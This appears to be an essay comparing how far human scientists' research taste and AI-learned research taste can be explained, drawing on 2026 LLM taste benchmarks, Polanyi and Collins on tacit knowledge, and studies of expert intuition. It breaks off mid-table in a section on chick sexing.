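# Whether human scientists' research taste is any more explicable than taste learned by AI

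## What research taste is, and the claim that imitated taste can be explained

Research taste is the ability to judge which research questions and approaches are worth pursuing before the results are known. Scientists use it when they choose a thesis topic, back one grant application over another or abandon an experiment halfway. Several groups are now trying to teach it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. A model can learn taste by copying expert scientists' choices or by training on records of how research turned out. Copied taste seems easier to explain, since a scientist can say why she chose one project over another. But that depends on how much of her judgment she can put into words, and on whether a model that copies her choices also learns her reasons.

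Suppose the head of a laboratory that builds software agents for searching biomedical papers has three proposals and money for one. The first would give the agents tools that working scientists use, such as ones for following citations and checking how reliable a source is. The second would let human experts approve or redirect the agents as they search. The third would add more practice questions. She picks the citation tools. When a student asks why, she answers that this plan is closest to how scientists really read, and that a month's work will show whether it helps. The first two proposals are real. Trehan and Chopra (2026) presented them to eight language models in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, and the researchers who ran the original project had recommended the citation tools.

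A choice is explicable when there is a true account of how the chooser made it that another person can understand and use. The head's answer may or may not be such an account. It is short, she gave it after the choice, and she could have said much the same in favour of the expert reviewers.

Definitions of taste differ over how much of it is reasoning. The AI Alignment Forum's *Research Taste*, a glossary entry on a website for AI safety researchers, calls it an intuition, a definition that almost implies people cannot explain their own taste. *TastyBench*, a proposal for testing language models, defines taste to include both intuition and good judgment. It also separates strategic taste, which is choosing a problem, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to attack it. The head's decision is mostly a matter of strategic taste.

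Whether taste can be explained matters in practice when people let AI choose research projects. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that AI agents doing safety research are likely to make different mistakes from humans, and that some of their solutions may rest on arguments people cannot evaluate. If the head of a laboratory cannot understand why a system prefers one project, they can judge the choice only by the system's track record, which takes years to build in research.

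### How researchers measure taste

Nobody can directly test whether the head chose the best project, because the two she turned down are never run. Researchers therefore evaluate taste with a proxy measure, and they disagree about which one to use.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, define taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, which they measure by citations. Trehan and Chopra object that citations reflect authors' visibility, journal prestige and networks of colleagues more than research quality, and that they take years to accumulate.

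Other groups use experts' preferences. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is a test built on AI safety researchers' rankings of proposals. Trehan and Chopra's own test also uses expert preferences. It has 80 pairs of directions from 19 machine learning papers, and each pair contains a next step that the paper's authors recommended and a plausible one borrowed from a similar paper. The models saw every pair in both orders and chose the authors' direction both times in 45.0% to 67.5% of pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Trehan and Chopra count a consistent choice of the borrowed direction as a different preference rather than an error.

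A third approach looks at what a whole field does next, rather than at individual experts. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, include in taste the choice of what to read as well as which problems and methods to pursue. They had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature of four areas of computer science, frozen at the end of 2025, and compared these with the papers that the same fields published between January and August 2026. For citations, they measured how much each document's reference list overlapped with that of its closest counterpart in the other set. For ideas, one language model reduced each document to five entries: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. A second model judged which entries matched, and rarer matches counted for more. If a share p of the human papers match another human paper on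 an entry, that entry has weight −log₂ p, so an entry that half of them match counts 1 and an entry that one in sixteen match counts 4.

Human papers don't match one another perfectly, so Zhong and colleagues used the degree of match among them as the baseline for the models. The models reached about 26% of that level on citations and 18% on ideas. They came closest to the papers on which problems to study and why, but almost never arrived at the same approach or plan. Eleven reviewers also rated 192 documents without knowing which were proposals and which were papers. Out of 100, they gave the proposals 50 for expected success and the papers 71, but the two differed by only about four points on presentation. Proposals with no counterpart among the 2026 papers did worst on expected success, and Zhong and colleagues infer that the models have weaker taste, not just different taste. The inference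 holds on average, but Llama 4 Scout complicates it. It matched the most human ideas of the six models and received the lowest ratings, so a model can agree more with a field and still have worse ideas.

Experiments offer a firmer standard where they are easy to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) sets the research problem and measures how much computing time a model needs to match a human expert's score when both only propose experiments and a separate program runs them. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing time the expert did. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had models propose and rank small experiments, then ran them all, so the results of the low-ranked experiments were known too. The models' first choices matched the experiment that AI auditors valued most, and did so more often than random picks. But Kanke found no evidence that they did better than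 taking the first experiment the model wrote down.

A model can therefore outdo experts by one of these measures and fall far short of them by another. The choice of measure also affects what there is to explain. An expert can answer the student's question about their own preference. But thousands of people produce a field's output for 2026 without any of them choosing it as a whole, and nobody chooses the result of an experiment.

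### Training by imitation and training by outcomes

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what it writes. Engineers train it by showing it an example, adjusting the parameters slightly to make the answer they want more likely, and repeating this many thousands of times. Fine-tuning means training an existing model in this way on examples of one particular task.

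In imitation training, the target answer is the one a human expert chose. A common method has the model score two proposals and predict which the expert prefers. If the proposals score a and b, the predicted chance that the expert prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the expert's picks. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model this way on pairs that the same scientist had rated, and pushed the two scores further apart when the scientist's ratings were further apart. On new biology pairs, the model agreed with the scientists 69% of the time about which was more novel. People train one another similarly. One exercise in Chris Olah's *Research Taste Exercises* is to write a list of research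 ideas and have a respected mentor rate each one.

Researchers can use the same method to train a model on outcomes by changing which answers count as correct. Tong and colleagues pair papers from the same field and year and reward the model for picking the one that drew more citations. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains small models to pick the better of two ideas before anyone runs the experiment.

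Some training data combines outcomes with human judgment. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, fine-tuned models to read a short research pitch and output one of four labels for the standing of the journal that published the work. For management research, they used 4,479 such examples. This is outcome training, because the labels record where each paper was published, but the papers were published because editors and reviewers judged them good enough. Citations are also decisions by other scientists. A model trained on outcomes may therefore absorb a good deal of human judgment without any record of whose it was.

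None of these methods requires the data to include reasons for the choices. The model that learns from the laboratory head is given only three proposals and her pick.

### The argument and the counter-argument

The argument that imitated taste is explicable runs as follows.

1. Scientists can give reasons for preferring one research direction to another, and other scientists can follow those reasons.
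2. An imitation-trained model makes the choices that scientists would make.
3. Each of its choices therefore has a reason that people can follow, namely the one a scientist would give for the same choice.
4. An outcome-trained model makes whatever choices went with good results, and nobody need ever have had a reason for them.
5. So people can explain imitated taste, and may be unable to explain taste learned from outcomes.

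The closest published statements concern AI systems in general. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), part of the essay "Supervise Process, not Outcomes" by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, compares two ways to build an adviser for business decisions. It could be trained towards actions that look good in hindsight, judged by returns, or it could imitate actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight. Ought prefers imitation, and hopes for AI systems in which people can in principle understand the role of every part. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) makes a similar case from an experiment that rewarded a model for each correct step in a mathematical solution, instead of only for the right final answer. OpenAI argues that this makes interpretable reasoning more likely because the model follows a process that humans approved, and that outcome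 supervision is generally harder to scrutinise.

Neither source supports the argument as far as it needs. OpenAI's researchers had people's verdicts on every step, and said they did not know how far the result would extend beyond mathematics. Ought's proposal depends on breaking a task into small pieces that each make sense alone. A list of the head's picks has neither steps nor such pieces. Ought also concedes that neural networks "are always in the outcomes-based regime to some extent", because training gives every part of the network whatever values make the whole work. A network fitted to the head's picks will keep any internal calculation that predicts them, whether it tracks her concern for how scientists read or the length of the proposal. So step 3 can fail even if step 1 is true.

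The counter-argument starts by denying step 1.

1. Much of what guides an expert's choice is tacit knowledge, which she uses but has not stated and, on stronger views such as the one associated with the philosopher Michael Polanyi, could not state.
2. The reasons she gives cover only part of what moved her, and she may have composed them afterwards.
3. A model fitted to her choices picks up whatever predicts them, stated or unstated.
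4. So the model's choices come with no better guarantee of a reason people can follow than those of an outcome-trained model.

Gong and colleagues hold a collective version of this view. They describe scientific judgment as knowledge contained in institutions' practices that no participant fully articulates. They cite a pooled analysis of 48 studies in which peer reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also cite their own test in management, in which eleven leading language models used written criteria that the team had drawn from experts. The models placed 31.1% of pitches in the right one of four tiers, where guessing gives 25%. A majority vote of journal editors and board members got 41.6%, and the best model fine-tuned on the publication record, which learned from labels alone, got 59.2%. They conclude that tacit standards are lost when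 they are turned into explicit instructions.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The written criteria were one attempt, and better criteria might have done better. Reviewers who disagree may each be applying a different standard that they could state clearly. The editors were also guessing a journal's standing from a pitch stripped of methods and results, which is not quite the judgment they make at work. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* concludes the opposite from its own models, arguing that the nuances of taste in each field are not ineffable because statistics can capture them. But nobody has stated the pattern that its model captures in 14 billion parameters, so the two papers are partly answering different questions.

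### Three questions, and two kinds of gap

It helps to ask separately:

1. Can an explicit rule reproduce the choices?
2. Does the chooser's own account match that rule?
3. Can someone who has the account make the same choices?

Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an example of an explicit rule for predicting a researcher's preferences in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*. They score research proposals on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. To compare two proposals, they multiply the difference in score on each criterion by a weight for how much the researcher values that criterion, then add the results. Conditional rules adjust the total in particular circumstances, and a total above zero predicts that the researcher prefers the first proposal. They estimate these fitted weights statistically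 from the researcher's choices instead of asking for them. Fifteen comparisons per researcher were enough to capture sharply different tastes among specialists in quantum algorithms, including cases where two people made opposite choices from the same pair. The weights alone missed some of these conflicts, but adding the conditional rules recovered them. However, the rule makes explicit only how the scores are combined, because a language model judges how novel or deep each proposal is.

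A rule may fit a chooser's decisions perfectly even if the chooser is unaware of it. Suppose the head says that closeness to scientific practice matters most to her, but her last forty decisions show that she nearly always takes the project with the quickest result. Her self-report accuracy, meaning how closely the weights she claims match the fitted weights, would then be low. The same check applies to a model that writes out its reasons. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* trained models to produce coherent explanations for their predictions, but a coherent explanation may have little to do with what produced the prediction.

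To answer the remaining question, we can give a colleague the head's account and some new proposals, and count how often the colleague's picks match the head's. The count needs a baseline because people in the same field agree to some extent anyway. In a small pilot by Trehan and Chopra, ten participants without an account chose the authors' direction in 61% of 95 decisions, where chance is 50%. An account is useful to the degree that it raises agreement above the baseline, which "I look for depth" might not do at all, even if it is true of the head.

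The gap between imitated and outcome-trained taste could be one of kind or one of degree. It is one of kind if some form of explanation is available for one chooser and impossible in principle for the other, and one of degree if the same measures apply to both and only the values differ. For example, the gap between the head and any model would be one of kind if she could observe her own reasons directly and nothing equivalent were ever possible for a machine. It would be one of degree if she and the model could both state weights, and hers were closer to the fitted ones. A model that gives no reasons does not by itself show a gap in kind, because explanation would have to be impossible in principle. The models that Gong and colleagues fine-tuned output only a single label because the team built them that way, and other researchers have already trained models to give an explanation along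 with a forecast.

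## Tacit knowledge: what Polanyi and Collins say cannot be told

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave the best-known reasons for thinking that scientists cannot fully explain their own judgment. He argued in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) that knowing is an art even in the strictest sciences. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". If that is true of choosing research problems, the laboratory head may be unable to give her student a full answer however hard she tries. But "cannot tell" has several meanings, and Polanyi's examples don't all support the same one.

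### Attending from one thing to another

When someone first uses a stick to feel their way through the dark, they notice it jerking against their palm. With practice, they stop noticing the jerks and instead feel the tip of the stick touching an object, such as a chair leg. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, Polanyi (1966) describes this as attending *from* the jerks *to* the object. The person has subsidiary awareness of the jerks, which they rely on without focusing on them, and focal awareness of the chair leg. Polanyi calls the act that joins the two kinds of awareness tacit knowing.

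People recognise a familiar face in the same way. They rely on its features, but any description they give would usually fit millions of other faces, as Polanyi (1962) points out in *Tacit Knowing*. British police at the time had witnesses build a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but used the result only as one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film of the man walking. The laboratory head may likewise rely on dozens of details in a proposal while thinking only about the project as a whole.

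For Polanyi, tacit knowledge need not be unconscious. A skier is intensely aware of controlling her body but cannot state the principles by which she keeps her balance. At the other extreme, he cites an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. People soon anticipated the shock when they saw a shock syllable, but picked out the wrong syllables when asked. This is good evidence that someone can have knowledge they cannot state. However, the experimenters could have stated it, because they had chosen the syllables. In a related experiment, some participants avoided the shocks consciously.

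Polanyi also held that attending to the particulars of a skill can destroy it. A pianist who concentrates on her fingers can paralyse herself, and a batsman who looks at his bat misses the ball. If you repeat the word "table" twenty times while attending to your lips and tongue, it stops meaning anything. He argued that each particular gets its meaning from what it contributes to the whole, and loses that meaning when a person attends only to it and stops relying on it for anything else.

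This argument applies only to what people can do at any one moment. A pianist can still study her fingering in the morning and perform in the evening. Polanyi himself says that analysing a whole can deepen our understanding of it, provided we put the parts back together afterwards. The laboratory head might lose her feel for a proposal while she lists its features, but still give a good account of her choice the next day.

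Her account could be correct and still be no use to the student. Polanyi's example is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall must steer into a curve on the side of the fall, and the radius of the curve should be proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed and α is the angle of imbalance. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this rule, and people with wrong ideas about how they balance can still ride.

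### How a scientist recognises a good problem

Polanyi's most striking example of tacit knowledge is the choice of a research problem. His argument comes from Plato's *Meno*, in which Meno asks Socrates how anyone can search for a thing without knowing what it is, or recognise it on finding it. *The Tacit Dimension* turns this into a dilemma. If you know what you are looking for, there is no problem to solve, and if you don't, you cannot expect to find it.

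Plato answered the dilemma by proposing that people remember truths from past lives. Polanyi rejects its assumption that people can state everything they know. Since scientists do find solutions, he concludes that they must know something about the answer that they cannot yet tell. He describes seeing a problem as sensing that scattered facts fit together in a way nobody has yet understood. He considers the problem good if this sense is true, and original if nobody else has it.

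In *Problem Solving*, an article he reused in *Personal Knowledge*, Polanyi (1957) says that recognising a problem that can be solved and is worth solving is itself a discovery. He compares searching for a solution to trying to recall a forgotten name, when a person feels the name getting closer and is often right. Someone choosing a problem has to guess whether it has an answer, whether their team can find it, and whether it will be worth the talent, labour and money. Polanyi says experience shows that people can do this with considerable reliability, but he gives no figures, and people can also feel close to an answer that never comes.

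Other philosophers doubt that solving the *Meno* puzzle requires tacit knowledge. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox*, a reply first published in 1974, argues that Polanyi's version is easy to escape without it. *Meno's Paradox in Context* (2014) describes an influential reading by Gail Fine and Terence Irwin, on which the puzzle depends on total ignorance. On this reading, someone with no idea of a thing cannot search for it, but a few true beliefs about it would be enough to start.

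Polanyi's own comparison with a crossword supports this reading. The solver doesn't know the word, but can say that it has a certain number of letters and means something badly needed in the Sahara. The laboratory head doesn't know which design will work, but she can say what would count as success, such as agents that find more of the relevant papers. People can put partial descriptions like these into words, and a partial description is enough to begin a search.

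But a crossword solver knows that an answer exists, because someone wrote the puzzle. A scientist could describe thousands of targets equally well, and many would turn out to be impossible or not worth the effort. It is harder to explain how she senses that one of them is within reach, but the *Meno* puzzle doesn't show that she can't explain it. She might be able to point out, for example, that a similar tool already works for legal documents.

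Polanyi also argues that no set of rules could produce discoveries. Anyone can retrace and repeat a procedure that follows definite rules, such as a sum in arithmetic, so he does not count its results as discoveries. A true discovery crosses what he calls a logical gap. He accepts that a person could solve a chess problem by mechanically trying every combination of moves, but says this crosses no gap. His claim is therefore true by definition, and it leaves open whether rules could be used to pick the same problems as a good scientist. In the same article he mentions machines that learn by keeping whatever habit succeeded in a series of random trials. Their learning resembles a simple form of outcome training, but he says he will disregard them.

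### What remains after listing the criteria

Polanyi did not think that scientific judgment was beyond description. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, says that scientists assess the depth of a problem and the importance of its likely solution mainly by their profession's standards of merit, and he lists these:

1. Plausibility, in the light of what scientists currently believe.
2. Scientific value, which combines accuracy, importance for the wider system of knowledge, and the intrinsic interest of the subject.
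3. Originality, which he measures by how much a discovery should surprise other scientists.

Polanyi says that physics makes up for its dull subject matter with accuracy and theoretical scope, while biology makes up for lower accuracy with the interest of living things. He adds that a scientist should choose a problem that is neither too hard nor too easy for her. A laboratory head could give her student all of these reasons.

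The list leaves out how to weigh the criteria against one another. Plausibility favours work that fits current beliefs and originality favours work that departs from them, but Polanyi says only that science needs this tension. It seems possible to fill this gap with fitted weights like those of Fan, Wang and colleagues, which let an outsider state at least roughly how a scientist trades one criterion against another, even if the scientist cannot.

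The list also gives no way to tell whether a particular idea is plausible or deep. In 1947 the physicist Lord Rayleigh published experiments that seemed to show that hydrogen atoms striking a metal wire gave it far more energy than anyone thought possible. Polanyi asked other physicists about the experiments. They could find nothing wrong with them, but none believed the results or thought the work worth repeating, and he says they apparently missed nothing. They could have said that the results conflicted with accepted physics, but it would have been harder to explain why this conflict counted against the experiments rather than the physics.

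Polanyi thinks that advice about such matters consists of maxims, and that applying a maxim is a skill. In his 1964 lecture *Commitment to Science*, and again two years later, he compares these maxims to a driving manual learned by heart. The manual becomes useful only as the learner connects its words to pedals and roads and eventually stops thinking about the text. He concludes that scientists can pass on their methods only as craftsmen do, by having apprentices work with a master.

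He also describes how, in 1945, the body that funded British universities asked the Royal Society for lists of neglected subjects that deserved support. Polanyi helped draw up the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial. Sir Charles Darwin, who had signed the request, called the reports "rather disappointing". But Polanyi opposed the plan from the beginning, and a committee looking for gaps across a science has a different task from a scientist explaining one choice.

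### Collins's three kinds, and two cases from the laboratory

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science at Cardiff University, thinks that "Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is" (quoted in Kiesling, *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, 2010). In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from stating it.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. According to Commoncog, a website about expertise, they may not have done so because they teach badly or don't realise that part of what they know is critical. Researchers who study experts at work often need weeks or months to draw this knowledge out.

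Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to say how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collins thinks science can describe much of it, and that the only reason the descriptions don't help us is that our brains and bodies are too slow to use them. If gravity were weak enough for a bicycle to topple slowly, a rider could balance by working out Polanyi's formula.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals acquire it by taking part. Riding a bicycle in traffic is an example, because it depends on local understandings about who gives way to whom. Collins sees no way to make this kind explicit.

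Taste in research problems probably contains little somatic knowledge, apart from a feel for which experiments are feasible. Much of it may be relational. The head may know that two other groups tried expert reviewers and gave up, but may not have thought to mention it. Her sense of what colleagues will find interesting is closer to collective knowledge, as are the institutional standards that Gong, Li and Zhou describe. But standards that keep changing may still be possible to state, since someone might describe a field's current interests quite well and have to revise the description every year.

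Collins's best-known evidence comes from laboratories that tried to copy the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. Researchers in Quebec built the first one, and Collins traced how knowledge of it spread through American laboratories to British ones. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, reports that nobody got a copy working from written information alone. Everyone who succeeded had personal contact with people who had built one, and advice from a go-between who had not built one was not enough. Even contact with a successful builder did not guarantee success.

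In an interview for Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the instructions lacked. The circuit diagram showed a large capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. Someone working only from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead too long. A long lead has high inductance, meaning it resists rapid changes in current, so the laser would not work. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would instead build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. A single sentence in the instructions could have supplied this relational knowledge, if anyone had known it was needed.

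His later study concerns the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire. A crystal with a high Q loses energy slowly when it vibrates, so it rings for a long time after a tap. Russian physicists had measured the Q of sapphire about twenty years before anyone in the West repeated their results, in the summer of 1999. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blames at least part of the delay on tacit knowledge of how to make the measurement not being passed on. Energy leaks out through whatever holds the crystal, so details such as the thread it hangs from and the grease on that thread affect the result. Collins, who watched the work at Glasgow University, emphasises personal contact but also suggests that a small addition to published reports would help others repeat experiments.

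In *Tacit knowledge*, Pinch (2013) questions some of Collins's examples and the conclusions he draws from them. Pinch also sees a tension with another of Collins's ideas, the experimenters' regress. Scientists decide whether a new instrument works by checking that it gives the right result, but they may need a working instrument to find out what the right result is. This matters much more for research taste than for a laser, since anyone can see whether a laser fires. If a student chooses different projects from the head of the lab, he may lack her tacit knowledge or he may have better taste, and it could take years to find out which.

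### Can skill consist in following stated rules?

Polanyi's point about maxims resembles an argument by the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle was attacking the idea that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. People can consider a rule well or badly. If doing anything well required first considering a rule, then considering that rule well would require considering another, and so on without end, so nobody could ever begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes Ryle's conclusion that we cannot define knowing how to do something in terms of knowing that something is true.

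Suppose the head follows the rule "prefer projects that give a clear result within a month". She has to judge whether the citation tools would give a clear result that soon, and whether a slower project deserves an exception this time. She could adopt further rules for both questions, but at some point she must apply a rule without consulting another.

In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson reject Ryle's conclusion. They argue that knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride, and so is knowledge of a fact. They reply to the regress that people don't have to separately consider a fact before they use it. Someone who knows that turning the knob opens the door normally just turns the knob. The regress fails whether "considering" means this kind of automatic use, which isn't something people do well or badly, or deliberate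 reflection, which people often skip when they use what they know.

Stanley and Williamson's reply does little to make skills easier to explain. They say that a skilled person knows the fact in a practical way, and may be able to express it only by demonstrating and saying "this is how". Someone could therefore accept their theory and still think that the head cannot put her taste into words. Ryle's argument, if it works, shows that having a rule is not enough to make somebody good at using it. It doesn't rule out a written rule that picks the same projects as the head does.

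### Three meanings of "cannot be told"

Knowledge may simply not have been said yet, like the need for a short lead on the laser. It may be something the person who has it cannot say, like the shock syllables, which the experimenters could name although the participants could not. Or it may be something nobody can say. Only knowledge of this last kind would make a scientist's choice of problem impossible to explain in principle.

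Scientists rarely list everything they noticed about a proposal, so some of what guides problem choice has not yet been said. Polanyi also makes it plausible that they could not say some of it even if they tried. He argues that discovery works like perception, with no sharp break between the two, and that people recognise faces by features they cannot name. The comparison suits a first hunch better than a considered decision, because recognising a face takes a moment, whereas a laboratory may spend weeks arguing over a grant application, much of it in words.

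Polanyi's arguments that nobody could explain problem choice are weaker. The pianist's paralysis doesn't make her skill inexplicable, because she can attend to the particulars of her playing at another time or let someone else study them. The *Meno* puzzle shows that scientists begin with incomplete knowledge of what they seek, but they might still be able to state all of that knowledge. His claim that rules cannot produce discoveries depends on how he defines a discovery.

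Polanyi also imagines a physiologist who has mapped everything that happens in a man's eyes and brain and still doesn't see what the man sees. He may be right, but an explanation of the head's choice only has to be true and usable by the student. It doesn't have to let him experience the choice as she did.

The remaining argument is that every statement has to be understood, and that understanding is always partly tacit. *Tacit Knowledge: Between Habit and Presupposition* (2014), a chapter on Collins, says he restates this as the more modest claim that strings of symbols mean nothing until someone interprets them. If the argument is sound, no account of how scientists choose problems can be complete. But no account of long division can be complete either, and teachers still explain it successfully.

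Polanyi needs more evidence to show that problem choice is especially hard to explain. The best evidence would be a careful study that broke down scientists' choices, as motion studies break down an athlete's movements, and found nothing a newcomer could use. Polanyi offers no such study. He says motion studies are always incomplete because the learner must still discover how to coordinate the movements, but he accepts that they can be useful in training.

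## How expert intuition forms, and how much of it experts can put into words

Polanyi compared seeing a good problem to recognising a face, but he said little about how people learn to do either. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning in chess players, firefighters, nurses and surgeons, and many psychologists now treat expert intuition as a form of memory. If they are right, ordinary features of a proposal trigger the laboratory head's hunches, and someone else might be able to list those features even if she can't.

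### Intuition as recognition

Herbert Simon, who worked in both psychology and economics, wrote that "intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), both endorse his definition, although Daniel Kahneman made his name studying errors of judgment and Gary Klein by studying skilled professionals at work. The account has four steps:

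1. A person meets many cases of the same kind and learns how they turn out.
2. She stores patterns from these cases in memory, together with what usually follows from them.
3. Something in a new case acts as a cue and brings one of the patterns back.
4. What she stored with the pattern comes to mind as a judgment, without the cue or the earlier cases.

The last step explains how an expert can be right without being able to say why. A nurse senses that a baby is gravely ill in the same way she notices that a friend looks tired.

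Much of the evidence comes from chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that masters consider about as many moves as weaker players do, but better ones. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) followed up another of his findings by testing a master, a strong amateur and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds, then set up as much of it as he could remember on an empty board. In middle-game positions from real games, which had 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions. The master's advantage therefore came from having seen similar arrangements before, not from a better memory in general.

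The players put the pieces down in bursts. Chase and Simon treated any pause longer than two seconds as the boundary between one remembered group, or chunk, and the next. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, compared with 2.4 for the beginner's. Chase and Simon had expected everyone to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master also recalled more chunks. A later study, *Expert Chess Memory*, supported the two-second boundary and found even larger chunks among masters. It extended the theory to include templates, which are larger structures in long-term memory.

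Chase and Simon thought that a player takes in the board too quickly to describe how he does it. But they could work out a good deal of what the master saw by studying the pauses. Over three quarters of his chunks were of three familiar types: chains of pawns, the usual defences around a castled king, and clusters of pieces of one colour. Someone else can therefore describe what an expert perceives, as happened with the shock syllables in the last section.

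The experiment had only one master, and it measured how well he remembered pieces, not how well he chose moves. According to Kahneman and Klein, Chase and Simon estimated that masters can recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which take about ten years of serious play to learn. A full account that listed them all might accurately describe how a master sees the board, but no student could use it.

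In the 1980s, Klein and his colleagues studied how fire commanders make decisions under time pressure, and found that the commanders relied on recognition. The researchers had expected each commander to compare two options, but most came up with only one. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of a plausible action and imagined carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the plan, and he moved on to another only if he could not easily fix the first. Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. Because the commander imagines the action deliberately, he can probably describe that step afterwards, but it is harder for him to say why that action came to mind first.

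The laboratory head had time to compare three proposals, so her decision was not much like a commander's. Recognition may matter more at an earlier stage, when she hears a dozen ideas in a week and encourages two, probably without anyone asking her why.

### Do experts follow rules without knowing it?

On Simon's account, intuition resembles a huge collection of rules of the form "if you see this pattern, consider that move", which the expert applies too quickly to notice. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of artificial intelligence, denied that experts follow rules at all, even unconscious ones. On his view, beginners need rules because they have no experience, and they stop using them as they improve. An expert responds to the whole situation, drawing on similar situations she has been in. If a student asks for her rules, she can only offer the kind that beginners use.

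If Simon is right, a patient investigator could list the cues behind the head's hunches and what each leads her to think. If Dreyfus is right, the list might still predict her choices, but it would not accurately describe how she made them.

The chess experiments don't show whether Simon or Dreyfus is right. Dreyfus could accept that a master does badly on random boards, because a random board is unlike anything he has played. The pauses show which pieces the master groups together, but not whether he then applies anything like a rule. Kahneman and Klein assume less than Simon does. They say that skilled intuition requires reliable cues that somebody could in principle specify, whether or not the expert can. This could be true however the expert's brain combines the cues. On either view, a list of reliable cues would be useful to a student who only wants to choose better projects.

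### When intuition deserves trust

An intuition can feel equally convincing whether it comes from skill or from a misleading resemblance. Kahneman and Klein argue that whether to trust it depends mainly on where the expert learned it, and they give two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under conditions that researchers can specify.

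Nurses and fire commanders meet both conditions fairly well. Stock pickers do not, because share prices already reflect any public information that would help predict them. Experts on world politics do no better. Philip Tetlock found that their long-term forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

Choosing research problems does not meet the conditions well. Suppose the head starts three projects a year and it takes four years to learn whether each was worth doing. After twenty years, she will have learned this about 48 projects. Professional chick sexers, who separate newly hatched female chicks from males, examine about a million birds a year, and an expert checks their decisions during training. The head also learns almost nothing about the proposals she turns down. She may never find out whether the expert reviewers would have worked better than the citation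 tools.

The feedback a lab head does get may mislead her. Kahneman and Klein describe a physician in the early twentieth century who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. Similarly, a lab head who believes in a project may give it her best student and the most money. If it then succeeds, she will probably credit her judgment in choosing it.

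Expertise in one part of a job need not extend to the rest. Auditors, for example, may be good at judging accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. In a review of many professions, the psychologist James Shanteau listed physicists, mathematicians and astronomers among the experts who perform well, and stockbrokers and college admissions officers among those who perform poorly. Even so, a physicist who is excellent at solving problems may be no better than her colleagues at predicting which problems will matter in ten years.

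Tactical taste is probably more trustworthy than strategic taste. A researcher can learn within days whether an experiment gave a clear answer, and can run hundreds of experiments in a career. The head draws on this experience when she tells her student that a month's work will show whether the citation tools help, but her sense that the project is important has been tested much less.

These conditions also affect whether she can explain her judgments. Kahneman and Klein say that skilled judges are often unaware of the cues that guide them, and that people without real skill are even less likely to know where their judgments come from. They also expect detailed studies of how professionals think to find useful cues more often in regular environments. So the head's intuitions about a field's distant future may be both the least reliable part of her taste and the hardest to explain.

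### Getting experts' knowledge into words

Chick sexing is often cited as a skill that experts can't explain. They look at a chick's rear end and see whether it is male or female, but *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that they often claim to have no idea how they do it. To find out what the experts were seeing, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area in a set of photographs. They noticed that a tiny bump in this area was rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. When they showed Carlson a sketch of the difference, he agreed that it distinguished the sexes.

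They tested the discovery on people with no experience of the task. Everyone judged 18 photographs, and half the people then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to look and what shape to look for. The scores below are the percentages of photographs each group judged correctly.

| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
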